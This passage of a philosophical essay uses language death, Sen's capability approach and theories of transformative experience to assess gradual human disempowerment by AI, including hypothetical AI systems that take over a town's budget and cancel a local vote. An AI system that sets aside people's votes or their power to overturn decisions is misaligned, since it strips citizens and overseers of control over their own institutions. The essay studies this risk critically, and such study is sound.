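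The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied later that year in *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992). He praised these linguists' work but denied that preserving languages is always the responsible course. Tanzania, for example, was promoting Swahili to unite the country and saw tribalism as a threat. His best-known example is a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers in Kenya. The man said that his teenage sons could still understand Dahalo but spoke only Swahili. He smiled as he said it and was proud that they had been to school. Ladefoged asked what right a linguist had to say that the man was wrong.

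In *Language Endangerment*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene calls Ladefoged an exception among writers on the subject, who say very little about what speakers themselves gain and lose by shifting to another language. The linguist John McWhorter goes further, calling language death "a symptom of people coming together" in an essay quoted in The Forward's *McWhorter Questions Efforts To Save Dying Languages*.

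Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in Scottish fishing villages, replied to Ladefoged in 1993 that the father's pride was only one stage of a longer process. Parents who face poverty or contempt have strong reasons to drop a language, but their descendants, who no longer face these pressures, often regret the loss. She also pointed out that a linguist who accepts a shift is taking a political position, just as one who resists it is. The linguist David Crystal later added that descendants "will not be in any position to choose" (quoted in Davis, 2026, *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*).

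Ladefoged and Dorian both rely on what the people concerned think, but they ask different generations. The father's smile is good evidence of how he felt, but weak evidence of how his sons would feel at 50. The descendants' regret is also limited evidence, because they already have the schooling and jobs that the shift was meant to bring. A grandson who misses Dahalo probably wishes he spoke both languages, not that he spoke only Dahalo and had never gone to school. His regret would show that the father had chosen badly only if the father could have brought up his sons speaking both languages.

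### What descendants say

Harrison met a woman in Siberia who was one of the last speakers of Tofa. Her daughter had recently asked why she hadn't taught her children the language, and she had no answer. But a younger member of the same community told Harrison that it was useless to try to understand what the old people were saying. Some last speakers elsewhere regard the shift to another language as progress.

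Many children of immigrants have publicly expressed regret at losing their parents' languages. Marwah, in *No words to describe one cost of immigration*, writes that she and others gave up these languages "foolishly, naively, defiantly but readily", and now can't communicate across generations. MPR News' *The heartache and grief of losing your parents' language* (2021) also mentions grandparents who can't speak to their grandchildren. But people who don't miss a language seldom write about it. Studies of heritage learners, who study a language their family once spoke, have the same bias. In a 1997 study, 24 Korean Americans who had already chosen to take a class said they were learning Korean partly to talk to relatives and feel closer to their community.

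A 2022 survey of Latinos by the Pew Research Center avoids this problem. About two-thirds of those whose families had been in the United States for three or more generations couldn't carry on a conversation well in Spanish. Of all Latinos surveyed, 85% thought it at least somewhat important that future generations speak Spanish, but 78% said a person didn't need to speak Spanish to be Latino. More than half of those who spoke little Spanish said other Latinos had made them feel bad about it, so some of the regret people express may be embarrassment.

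Davis, a computer scientist, never learned Yiddish, the native language of six of his eight great-grandparents, and reports no regret about it. He studied Hebrew for years at school, enjoys knowing it, and guesses that few of his ancestors would have minded that he doesn't know Yiddish. Hebrew connects him to the same tradition, which may make Yiddish easier to do without.

Some Native American communities feel the loss much more strongly. In 2004 the sociologist Les Whitbeck and colleagues published the Historical Loss Scale, a list of 12 losses that includes land, language, culture and traditional spiritual ways. They had 143 American Indian parents in the upper Midwest report how often they thought about each one. Roughly a third thought about the loss of their language at least once a day, although the government policies that had done most of the damage went back generations. The parents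 also reported how these losses made them feel, and those who thought about them more often tended to report more anger, anxiety or depression.

The questions remind people of losses they might not have mentioned themselves. The sample comes from reservations, where families and schools pass on the history, and leaves out people whose ancestors moved away and stopped identifying with the tribe. Over longer periods, a whole population can stop missing a language. Few people in France miss Gaulish, which their ancestors abandoned for Latin around 1,500 years ago, and hardly anyone could say what was lost, because little of it survives in writing.

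### Language and youth suicide

Losing a language might also harm people who never mention the loss. In 2007 the psychologists Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared about 150 First Nations communities in British Columbia, Canada. The youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language, and about 97 per 100,000 in the others.

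This correlation is between communities, so it doesn't show that young people who spoke the language were less likely to kill themselves than their neighbours who didn't. Few communities had so many speakers, and in small populations a handful of deaths can change the rate a lot. Davis also questions research of this kind because people already doing well may be more eager to learn the language.

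Chandler and Lalonde had earlier found lower suicide rates in communities that had more control over their own affairs, for example by governing themselves or running their own schools, health services and police. Language knowledge predicted suicide rates even after the researchers took these factors into account. The earlier result bears more directly on human influence because it links well-being to control over institutions, but it is also only a correlation across communities.

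### Bringing a language back

Reviving a language is stronger evidence of regret than a survey answer, because it takes years of effort. In 1972, activists presented New Zealand's parliament with a petition of more than 30,000 signatures asking for Māori to be taught in schools. Many of the organisers were young people who had grown up without the language. Since the 1980s, "language nests" have brought in fluent speakers to talk to small children (New Statesman, 2026). Still, only about one in five Māori said in the 2018 census that they could hold an everyday conversation in the language.

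The share of people in Wales who speak Welsh fell from over 40% in 1911 to under 19% in 1991. It has since stayed between about 18% and 21%, partly because many parents who speak no Welsh send their children to schools that teach in it. These parents are choosing for their children a language that their own parents or grandparents had given up, though some may simply prefer the local Welsh school.

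Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had had no fluent speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began working to revive it in 1993. She studied linguistics with Hale and used a 17th-century Bible translation, along with deeds and letters that Wampanoag people had written. Her daughter grew up speaking it.

Such revivals depend on records made before the descendants wanted them. In the early 1970s Alf Palmer, the last fluent speaker of Warrungu in Australia, told the visiting linguist Tsunoda that the language would die with him and asked Tsunoda to "put it down properly". In *Language Endangerment and Language Revitalization*, Tsunoda (2016) reports that about 30 years later he used what he had learned to teach Palmer's granddaughter and great-granddaughters.

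Wanting a language back is often not enough to revive it. Juan Carlos's sister told Hitt that she hoped to learn Kawesqar the following year, but Hitt wasn't convinced. Davis also quotes the linguist Suzanne Romaine, who says nobody can revive a badly eroded language without transforming it. Children who learn it at school often don't pick up its most irregular and complex parts, so even a successful revival may recover only some of what older speakers had.

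### When people can no longer use a concept

Sometimes people keep their language but lose the way of life that gave some of its words a use. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear discusses the Crow, a people of the northern Plains who settled on a reservation in the 1880s. Their chief Plenty Coups told his biographer about his youth but would say little about the years after the buffalo disappeared. "After this nothing happened," he said, although he had gone on to farm, travel and defend Crow land in Washington.

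Lear considers what it would mean if this were literally true. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coup", for instance by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. He could also plant a coup-stick in the ground and refuse to retreat past it. After the United States stopped war between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could no longer mark a boundary he would die to defend. Even cooking a meal had once helped prepare people for hunting and battle. Lear doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups meant, and the chief may simply have been grieving.

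This differs from an adaptive preference, because someone who no longer wants grapes can still eat them. A young Crow man in 1920 could learn exactly what counting coup had been and wish he could do it, but nothing he did would have qualified as counting coup. In a society run by AI, people might similarly keep voting when no result could change what the government did. Their grandchildren could define "voting out a government" in an exam without ever being able to do it. If asked in a survey whether they missed it, they might have nothing in their own experience to relate the question to.

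A concept can come back into use if people still know the rules for applying it. During the Second World War a Crow soldier, Joe Medicine Crow, disarmed a German in hand-to-hand combat and drove off German officers' horses. When he came home, elders recognised these and his other deeds as those required of a war chief. Lear also argues that Plenty Coups had "radical hope", a trust that the Crow could live well again in a way he couldn't yet describe. If that hope was reasonable, the end of a way of life doesn't prove that what follows will be worse.

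### How far the comparison holds

Parents' sensible decisions about language can add up to a loss that some of their descendants mourn and others never think about. Even if the generation that makes the change is content with it, later generations may feel differently. Generational amnesia only partly explains why descendants differ, because some of them know what their grandparents spoke and don't mind the change.

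But many communities were forced to give up their languages. Constantine Mukhaev, another of the last Tofa speakers, told Harrison that his teacher beat him when he couldn't answer in Russian. According to an essay from the American Academy in Berlin, languages are being "hounded out of existence" rather than dying natural deaths. Descendants of people treated this way may be angry about the injustice as well as sad about the language. If people handed over their institutions to AI willingly, their descendants would have less to be angry about, and might regret the loss less even if it was just as large.

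People who gave up a language also usually gained entry to another human culture, and sometimes gained influence. The philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, whom Davis quotes, acknowledges that France imposed French on its regions violently, but notes that afterwards a farmer from Brittany and a lawyer from Provence could read the same newspaper and serve on the same jury. Relative disempowerment, however, would bring people material comfort but no comparable say in anything else.

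Reviving a language takes influence too. Māori activists could petition a parliament, and the Catawba, a Native American people, won $50 million in 1993 after suing over land. According to Hitt, money from such lawsuits has helped tribes pay for language programmes. People who had lost influence over courts and parliaments would lack the means to regain it.

After gradual disempowerment, people might also have nobody to learn from. While Wampanoag had no speakers, other peoples kept their own languages, and a linguist at a university could help to reconstruct it. If people lost influence everywhere, archives might still describe how juries and elections had worked, but nobody could watch one at work in any society. A few countries that kept running their own institutions could preserve living examples, provided they could withstand competition from countries that had handed theirs over to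 AI.

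## Capabilities as a standard that does not depend on contentment

Two people whose families lost a language may have lost the same thing even if one mourns it and the other never thinks about it, so their feelings are a poor guide to the size of the loss. The capability approach, which Amartya Sen introduced in lectures in 1979, judges how well people are doing mainly by what they are able to do and be, and treats happiness as one good among several.

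### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. A fasting person and a starving person may be equally malnourished, but only the fasting person could eat well.

A conversion factor is anything that affects whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for someone without legs. Even if that person found the bicycle delightful, they would still lack transport.

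Political rights need converting too. Every resident of a town may have the right to speak at council meetings, but a nurse who works nights can't use it if the council always meets in the evening.

### Well-being and agency

Sen distinguishes a person's well-being, which is how well their own life goes, from their agency, which is their pursuit of whatever goals they value, including goals that do nothing for them. Suppose a woman has spent years persuading her town to run buses to a village where she doesn't live. An AI system then takes over the town's budget. Her well-being rises because the system cleans up the air and shortens the queue at her clinic, but her agency falls because nobody can now get it to change a bus route.

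Her case is harder to judge if the system runs more buses to the village than she ever secured. Sen separates the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is whether people can get what they value, from the process aspect, which includes whether they make the choice themselves. He accepts that the two can conflict, and that someone with more direct control may be less able to bring about what they value. In this case the woman has more opportunity but less part in the process, and Sen has no general rule for deciding which aspect matters more.

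The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, in which people live well only through their own choices and efforts and being looked after hardly counts. Pettit (2001) thinks this criticism would be damaging if it were accurate, but Sen's treatment of malaria suggests that it is inaccurate. Sen says that eliminating malaria improves the capability of everyone in the area, although it gives them no extra options. Good care by an AI system can therefore count as a gain, but it doesn't replace the agency that people lose.

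### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection to it

Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes life, health, play and affiliation with others. The two most directly related to influence are practical reason and control over one's environment. Practical reason means being able to form an idea of a good life and to reflect critically on one's plans. Control over one's environment has a political side, "being able to participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life", and a material side, which covers owning property, seeking work on equal terms and using practical reason at work.

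Nussbaum holds that governments must secure a minimum level, or threshold, of each central capability for everyone. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as holding that no central capability can be taken away without violating human dignity. On this view, excellent health care can't make up for a lack of political control. People may still choose not to use a capability, for example by not voting.

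A threshold is much less helpful for spotting a gradual loss. If people's political control falls from far above the minimum to just above it, they have lost a great deal, but their government has still met its obligation. Nussbaum's thresholds are demanding, though. She has suggested that no country meets all of them yet, although Finland may be close.

Sen refuses to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. He argues that a fixed list would leave no room for democracy or for values people may come to hold later, so the people concerned should choose and weigh the capabilities through public reasoning. They needn't agree on exact weights. If some value a unit of literacy at half a unit of health and others at a fifth, they can all still agree that one unit of literacy and two of health are better than two of literacy and one of health.

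### A town that no longer sets its budget

The woman's town makes 100 budget decisions a year. Residents used to be able to overturn 60 of them by calling a binding vote, but since the AI system took over they can overturn only five. Researchers could evaluate the change with any of three measures.

| Measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: average rating of life from 0 to 10 | 7.2 | 7.4 | Slight gain |
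| Preference: decisions most residents agree with when announced | 70% | 82% | Clear gain |
| Capability: decisions residents could overturn | 60% | 5% | Severe loss |

All three results can be correct. The system may well choose better than the council did, and residents may enjoy the outcomes. But most residents disagree with 18 of this year's decisions, and residents can overturn five at most, so at least 13 unpopular decisions will stand whatever they do. If the system starts to choose badly, satisfaction and agreement will fall only after the damage has begun, whereas the capability measure shows in advance that residents have few ways to respond.

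Better services also expand what people can do, so the capability measure doesn't prove that the change was bad overall. Suppose an index of the town's services rises from 70 to 78. Using Sen's method, residents discuss how much a percentage point of budget control is worth, and their answers range from a fifth to half of a point of services. The loss of 55 points of control is then worth between 11 and 27.5 points of services, which is more than the gain of 8, so they can all agree that the town is worse off. If services had improved by 20 points, they would disagree. Nussbaum would object to adding up the items, since she treats a shortfall in any one of them as important in itself.

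### When a right is not a capability

The 60% figure is meaningful only if residents could have overturned those decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. If the AI system's budget runs to 4,000 pages and objectors have ten days to submit a costed alternative, the town's statutes might still list 60 decisions as open to challenge even though nobody could challenge them in practice.

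Researchers can't tell whether people are able to contest decisions just by counting successful challenges, because people may not object if they are content or think objecting is hopeless. Researchers could instead pick decisions at random, recruit ordinary residents to contest them, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. This would be expensive, and critics of the capability approach have long complained that it needs information nobody can collect, such as the full range of choices a person really has.

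The opposite problem arises if the company that runs the system changes the budget whenever residents ask, although it has no duty to. Residents would seem to have a lot of influence in tests, but the company could stop listening next year. The philosopher John Alexander argues that a capability is incomplete if it depends on other people's goodwill. Researchers should therefore record which powers residents hold by right.

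A single percentage also doesn't show who has influence or over what, a limitation that Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge of their own scale. Nussbaum's approach, as summarised in Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011), treats each person as an end and doesn't rely on averages. Perhaps retired homeowners called nearly all of the town's votes, and a tenant with two jobs never had much say. The five decisions still open may also matter more than the other 95. If one of them is whether to renew the AI contract, residents can take back the whole budget when the contract expires, provided someone in town still knows how to draw up a budget.

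### Individual opportunities and collective influence

Measuring each resident's opportunities separately can miss what residents are able to do together. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, took inspiration from Sen in designing a measure of human power that AI systems could try to preserve. It uses no list of valuable goals and makes no guess about what people actually want. In simplified notation, a person's power is

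I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum covers every goal g the person might have, and C(g) is roughly the probability that the goal comes about if they pursue it. (The full formula also counts distant goals for less.) Someone who can be sure of achieving whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Because the measure covers all possible goals, people's power doesn't fall just because they want less.

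Suppose a resident can be sure of achieving any of seven private goals, and the town is about to vote on whether to close its library. With thousands of voters, the resident has about a 50% chance of getting the result they want, whichever it is. The squared probabilities sum to 7 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 7.5, which gives 2.91 bits. If an AI system cancels the vote and guarantees that the library stays open, the sum is 7 + 1 + 0 = 8, which gives 3 bits. The resident's measured power has therefore gone up, even though the town can no longer decide whether to keep the library.

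Heitzig and Potham calculate a population's power entirely from the power of its individual members, giving extra weight to those who have least. They don't try to capture every aspect of power, and it is reasonable to value reliable results, but the library example suggests that a measure of this kind needs a separate measure for groups. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the largest scale as humanity's collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine its future. The share of budget decisions that residents can jointly overturn measures this capacity on a small scale.

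An AI system can also give people more options while taking away their control over which options exist. The town's system might offer every household 40 leisure packages, where the council offered three, but ignore requests for any others. Counting options would show a large gain, but Sen rejects this measure because being able to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than being able to vote. To measure control over the options, researchers would have to find out whether residents could get an option added or withdrawn.

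### Indicators for whole societies

Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose measure how much AI systems do, not who could stop them or change the result. Each would be more informative alongside a question about who has that capability.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Question about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Amount AI systems spend without supervision | Could the owners or the public stop the spending, and how quickly? |
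| Culture | How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | Could people who wanted human company or teaching find it? |
| State | AI's role in law, policy and security | How often does a well-founded objection change the outcome? |

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which is already close to a capability measure.

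Businesses have begun to collect some of this information for other reasons. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) scores companies on how many of their recurring decisions they automate. A company where people make every decision gets 1 point, one that automates 30–55% of decisions but lets people override them gets 7, and one that automates more than 55% and has people review only exceptions gets 9. The index is meant to help firms find value in AI, so it gives higher scores for the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But researchers studying influence could use the same answers, because they distinguish decisions that people can override from those they rarely see.

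*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four parts: the share of popular works that people create, the share of decisions about distributing those works that people make, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-produced culture is. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights.

An average can hide a loss in one part when another part gains. With equal weights, the index would stay level if people's share of creative work fell by 30 points and diversity rose by 30. Sen had similar doubts about the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, schooling and income. He accepted it because his colleague Mahbub ul Haq argued that only a single number could draw attention away from GDP per person.

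Sahoo would also have regulators step in if any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If the limit were 5 points, a part that fell by 4 points a year could drop from 80 to 40 in a decade without triggering this rule. The rule has a shifting baseline because it compares each year only with the one before. Sahoo's fixed warning levels, which would prompt the assemblies to review their rules, could catch a slow decline if nobody lowered them.

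### How independent the standard is

Whether residents can overturn a decision depends on the town's rules and how they work in practice. The test is what residents could do if enough of them wanted to, so the result doesn't change when they stop caring. The test has to assume that enough of them want to, because other people's contentment can limit one person's influence. For example, a campaigner who needs 500 signatures to call a vote may fail because her neighbours have lost interest.

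The choice and weighting of capabilities depend much more on what people have come to want. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, warns that people who have learned to expect little may leave important capabilities off a list they draw up democratically. Adaptation can also affect which opportunities people take. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a group of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so. Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development research, so researchers shouldn't assume that every low aspiration is a result of adaptation.

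The result for the town can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose residents repeat the exercise 20 years later and value a point of budget control at only a twentieth to a tenth of a point of services. The same loss of 55 points is now worth between 2.75 and 5.5 points of services, less than the gain of 8. With the same figures for services and control, residents who would once all have agreed that the change made the town worse off now all agree that it was an improvement.

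Sen's method has no obvious defence against this. He holds that shared institutions have value only through the reflective choices of the people concerned. If people on reflection no longer care about speaking a minority language, he thinks their choice should outweigh any claim the language has to continue. Residents could drop budget votes from their list for the same reason. Sen does insist on critical scrutiny of prevailing values. This scrutiny might bring old reasons for voting back into the discussion, but only if somebody still knows and presents them.

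Nussbaum's list is more stable and has barely changed over years of discussion across cultures. Some critics find this suspicious because the list may simply reflect the values of a modern American liberal. A fixed list can also be criticized as paternalistic. And Nussbaum wants each society to debate the list and set its own thresholds, so the minimum level of political control could fall even if the list never changed.

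Researchers can therefore measure capabilities without relying on contentment, but contentment can still influence which capabilities people decide matter. Researchers can reduce this influence by publishing the results for each capability separately and keeping a record of earlier weights. Readers in 20 years could then see that the town's verdict had changed only because the weights had changed.

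### Valuing opportunity without a list

The economist Robert Sugden wants to avoid collective judgments about what people have reason to want. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) offers a way to assess economic systems without assuming that people's preferences are consistent. An opportunity, in Sugden's sense, is something a person has the power to bring about if they choose. Having more opportunities is always in a person's interest, whatever they want now, because they will be able to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have.

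In 2006 Sugden compared Sen with John Stuart Mill and sided with Mill. Both accept that people's desires can adapt to their circumstances. Sen would use a democratic process to judge what it is rational to desire. Mill, as Sugden reads him, would let people act on whatever desires they have, provided that resources are fairly distributed at the start. Sugden fears that Sen's approach could let society restrict people's liberty based on its own view of what is best for them.

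Sugden's criterion holds up well when people's preferences adapt. If the town had only abolished budget votes, residents would have lost an opportunity, even if none of them wanted to vote. But the town also gained better services and 37 extra leisure packages. Neither set of opportunities contains the other, so the principle that more opportunity is better can't rank them. Judging that the votes mattered more than the packages requires some view about what is worth having, which Sugden set out to do without.

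*Reason, Freedom and Well-being*, Sen's 2006 reply, acknowledges a debt to Mill but finds tensions within Mill's theory. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* concludes that Sugden's objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach but has less force against a broader one. Sen thinks the narrow reading leaves too little room for liberty. The paper adds that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on any desire that doesn't harm others.

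Sen's process aspect of freedom also suggests that extra options don't always leave people more in charge of their lives. People with thousands of options may be overwhelmed and take whatever an assistant puts at the top. They could still choose something else, so they have lost nothing by Sugden's criterion. Sen would also ask whether they can examine and revise their preferences. Residents who have never known a budget vote, for example, would need to be able to find out what such votes were for.

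## Judging a change from before it and after it

The residents of the town that handed its budget to an AI system reached opposite verdicts 20 years apart, although the figures for services and control were the same. They weighed services against control differently, possibly because of the change itself. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide whose values to use.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individual lives. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't say whether his earlier or later judgment of this outcome was right, but asks of any verdict, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

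### Experiences that change the judge

In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul named such changes "transformative experiences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time often does both.

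Paul's best-known example is a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say you can't understand until you try it. You can't imagine the life well enough to know how much you would like it, and your friends may like it only because they are now vampires. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. They can still decide whether they want to discover a new life and the new preferences that come with it.

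People today can't fully know what it would be like to grow up in a society where AI systems made every important decision. But they could know a good deal about that society without living in it, such as whether anyone could remove a government that began to treat people badly. Paul's argument is about what an experience is like, so it weakens predictions about whether people would be miserable or content much more than predictions about what they would be able to do.

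### Opting, converting and drifting

The person in the vampire example is at least offered a choice. In *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes such decisions from two other ways people enter a new life.

| Way of changing | What the person believes at the time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | There is a real choice, and it will change them for good | Edward VIII gives up the British throne to marry |
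| Converting | Their life is about to change, and they have no choice | St Paul becomes a Christian |
| Drifting | They are making ordinary choices, with no turning point in sight | A temporary job becomes a career |

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes drifting as entering a future through inertia, circumstance or procedural momentum. The term describes only how people arrive at a life. That life may turn out well or be painful, whether they drifted into it or chose it knowingly.

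Gradual disempowerment closely fits the idea of drifting. A government might let AI draft its tax letters, five years later let it assess benefit claims, and after 15 years let it write a budget that parliament passes unread. Each time, ministers would have made a real decision about something small, but nobody would ever have decided whether people should go on running the country. Ullmann-Margalit wrote only about personal decisions and excluded those made in official roles, so applying her idea to a government stretches it. Carel and Kidd (2019) make that extension easier to justify by arguing in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually.

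Small steps can be a sensible way to approach a big change. Couples who live together before marrying learn something from the experiment and can still separate. Small steps are more dangerous when each one makes the next harder to refuse.

Drifting also makes the result harder to judge. Ullmann-Margalit observes that people who opt keep comparing their lives with the option they rejected, as Edward VIII could compare his exile with the reign he gave up. People who drift never rejected anything, so they may have no such alternative to compare against. They also have no obvious date that separates before from after.

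Ji adds that AI can make drift look like choice. When a system ranks careers for a student and the student picks the top one, the student seems to have decided, although the system had already influenced which futures looked realistic. A referendum on renewing a government's AI contract could similarly seem to be the voters' decision, even if the system had drafted the options and estimated their costs.

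### Four candidates for judge

People living before the change know what they stand to lose, and the change has not yet shaped their values. But they don't know what the new life is like, and they may dread something that would not trouble them once it came, as the man who feared becoming boring did. Their circumstances have shaped their values too, since they learned what to want from the institutions they grew up with.

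People who live after the change know the new life, and it is the one they have to live. But the change produced the values behind their approval. Those values may well be their own by the usual tests. Still, if a change reliably makes people approve of it, they will approve whether it was good or bad, so their approval can't show which it was.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, he argued, that one is more desirable. Mill's competent judges could include people who remember life before AI-run institutions and have also lived under them for years.

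Mill describes how such judges could lose their competence. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed", and says people who have no time or opportunity to use their higher tastes may lose them. They then pursue lesser pleasures because these are the only ones they can still enjoy. Someone who last helped run anything 30 years ago might be in this position. The competent judges of a slow change would also grow old and die, perhaps before the change was complete. One partial remedy would be to ask people who had moved between countries with more and less AI in government. This would have to include people who had moved in each direction, since the order in which they lived the two lives might affect their answer.

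The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015) discusses a similar case in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally whether to have a child by asking mothers about its value. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist and take this as a sign that having children was the better choice.

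The remaining candidate is an imaginary ideal observer, described by the philosopher Roderick Firth in 1952, who knows all the relevant facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience and has no personal stake. Such an observer would understand both lives. But in the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised related theories, which define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. Knowing a life from the inside may require the personality of someone who lives it, and one mind can't have every personality at once. A person who has loved independence may be unable to appreciate dependence as a contented dependant does. Even an observer who could appreciate both lives would need some values of their own to weigh them, and earlier and later people would disagree about which values those should be. Nobody can consult this observer anyway, so any verdict reported on the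 observer's behalf comes from a real person living before, during or after the change.

### Weighting earlier and later selves

If no single judge is satisfactory, several could judge together. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the current chief executive and decides for them all. It uses its own beliefs about the world, but for values it takes a weighted average of how much each self values a possible life.

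A simple example has one earlier self and one later one. Keeping influence is worth 10 to everyone who lives with it. Handing it over is worth 4 to the earlier self and 12 to the later self, whose values have changed. If the earlier self has weight w and the later self has the rest, handing over scores

4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

This beats 10 only if w is below 0.25.

| Weight on the earlier self | Keeping influence | Handing it over |
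|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 8 |

The later self must therefore count more than three times as much as the earlier one. If the change in values were larger, the later self would need less weight. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman called Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she would always value at 6, or a police officer, which she values at 2 now but would value at 18 after years in the job. She should join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

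This is awkward because a change could be justified just by making people like it enough. If the later self valued handing over at 50, handing over would score higher whenever w was below about 0.87. Pettigrew replies that a future self should get less weight the further its values are from the present self's. Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to become less generous by the time he retires. Even if the older Fernando wants the money intensely, his wish doesn't automatically win, because it gets less weight as his values become more extreme.

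But if closeness determines the weights, the result depends on who is doing the weighting. An earlier self might give itself 0.6, in which case handing over scores 7.2 and loses. The later self might give the earlier one only 0.2, in which case handing over scores 10.4 and wins. Both would have followed the method correctly. Drifting makes this worse. If people first consider the question halfway through, when they already value handing over at 9 instead of 4, it scores 12 − 3w and wins whenever their weight, w, is below about 0.67.

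### Whether the two scales match

The calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves. If the later self merely scored more generously, so that its 12 meant the same as the earlier self's 9, handing over would score 9 − 5w and could never reach 10. The same problem arises in life satisfaction surveys when respondents reinterpret the scale.

Pettigrew considers several ways to match the scales. One is to give everybody's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. But then a man could raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, because the ice cream would be further from the bottom of the scale. Another is to find something a person values as much as ever. For example, Aneri might still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount after joining the police. This shows how large a point is on each scale but not where zero lies, and the calculation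 needs both.

Pettigrew's own solution is to have people match differences in how much they value things. Aneri might judge that her liking for a police officer's life has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer one outcome to another. Two such matches fix the whole scale. She can make them without measuring how strongly she feels, as long as she remembers how strongly she used to feel. Her granddaughter could not make the comparison, because she never had the earlier values.

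### Why later gladness may prove little

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, finds this sensible in ordinary cases, such as working on a paper instead of going to the cinema. The person who works will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice, so the gladness is evidence that it was better.

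The same reasoning fails for a 14-year-old who is considering having a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this gladness will be reasonable, but that she should still wait. Her future preference will rest on love for a particular child, and she doesn't love that child yet. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too.

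Harman's point differs from the complaint about adaptive preferences, because the mother's gladness involves no mistake or self-deception. Her gladness is reasonable, but it is poor evidence about what she should have done. Stronger gladness isn't better evidence either. Harman describes a mother of four who knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of having prudently stopped at four.

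Love can undermine the evidence, and Harman says the same of gladness that comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A man who dislikes authority might join the Army Reserves in peacetime, come to value toughness and obedience, and be glad he joined. Harman doesn't think that predicting this gladness gives the man a good argument for joining. Someone who had grown used to AI-run institutions might likewise find it hard to identify with a version of themselves who attended council meetings.

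In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why such gladness is hard to avoid. People who wholeheartedly affirm their lives are committed to affirming whatever those lives depended on, even if it was objectionable. Someone whose cherished career depends on a rich university in an unequal society can't consistently affirm the career and wish the inequality had never existed. Wallace doesn't think this makes the inequality right. Similarly, a woman in 2080 who had met her husband and found her vocation in a society run by AI might be unable to wish that people had kept their influence, because she would then be wishing away her marriage.

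Pettigrew goes further than Harman and rejects the reasoning even in ordinary cases, because it compares the wrong things. Suppose someone is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and will be glad to have read whichever they pick. After reading the bleak one they might value having read it at 3, but if they had read the cheerful one, they might have valued that at 8. The useful comparison is between the 3 and the 8, and they can't infer either number from being glad they read the bleak one. Likewise, in the example about influence, the later self's 12 should be compared with the 10 that the same person would have felt after keeping influence, not with the later self's low opinion of that life.

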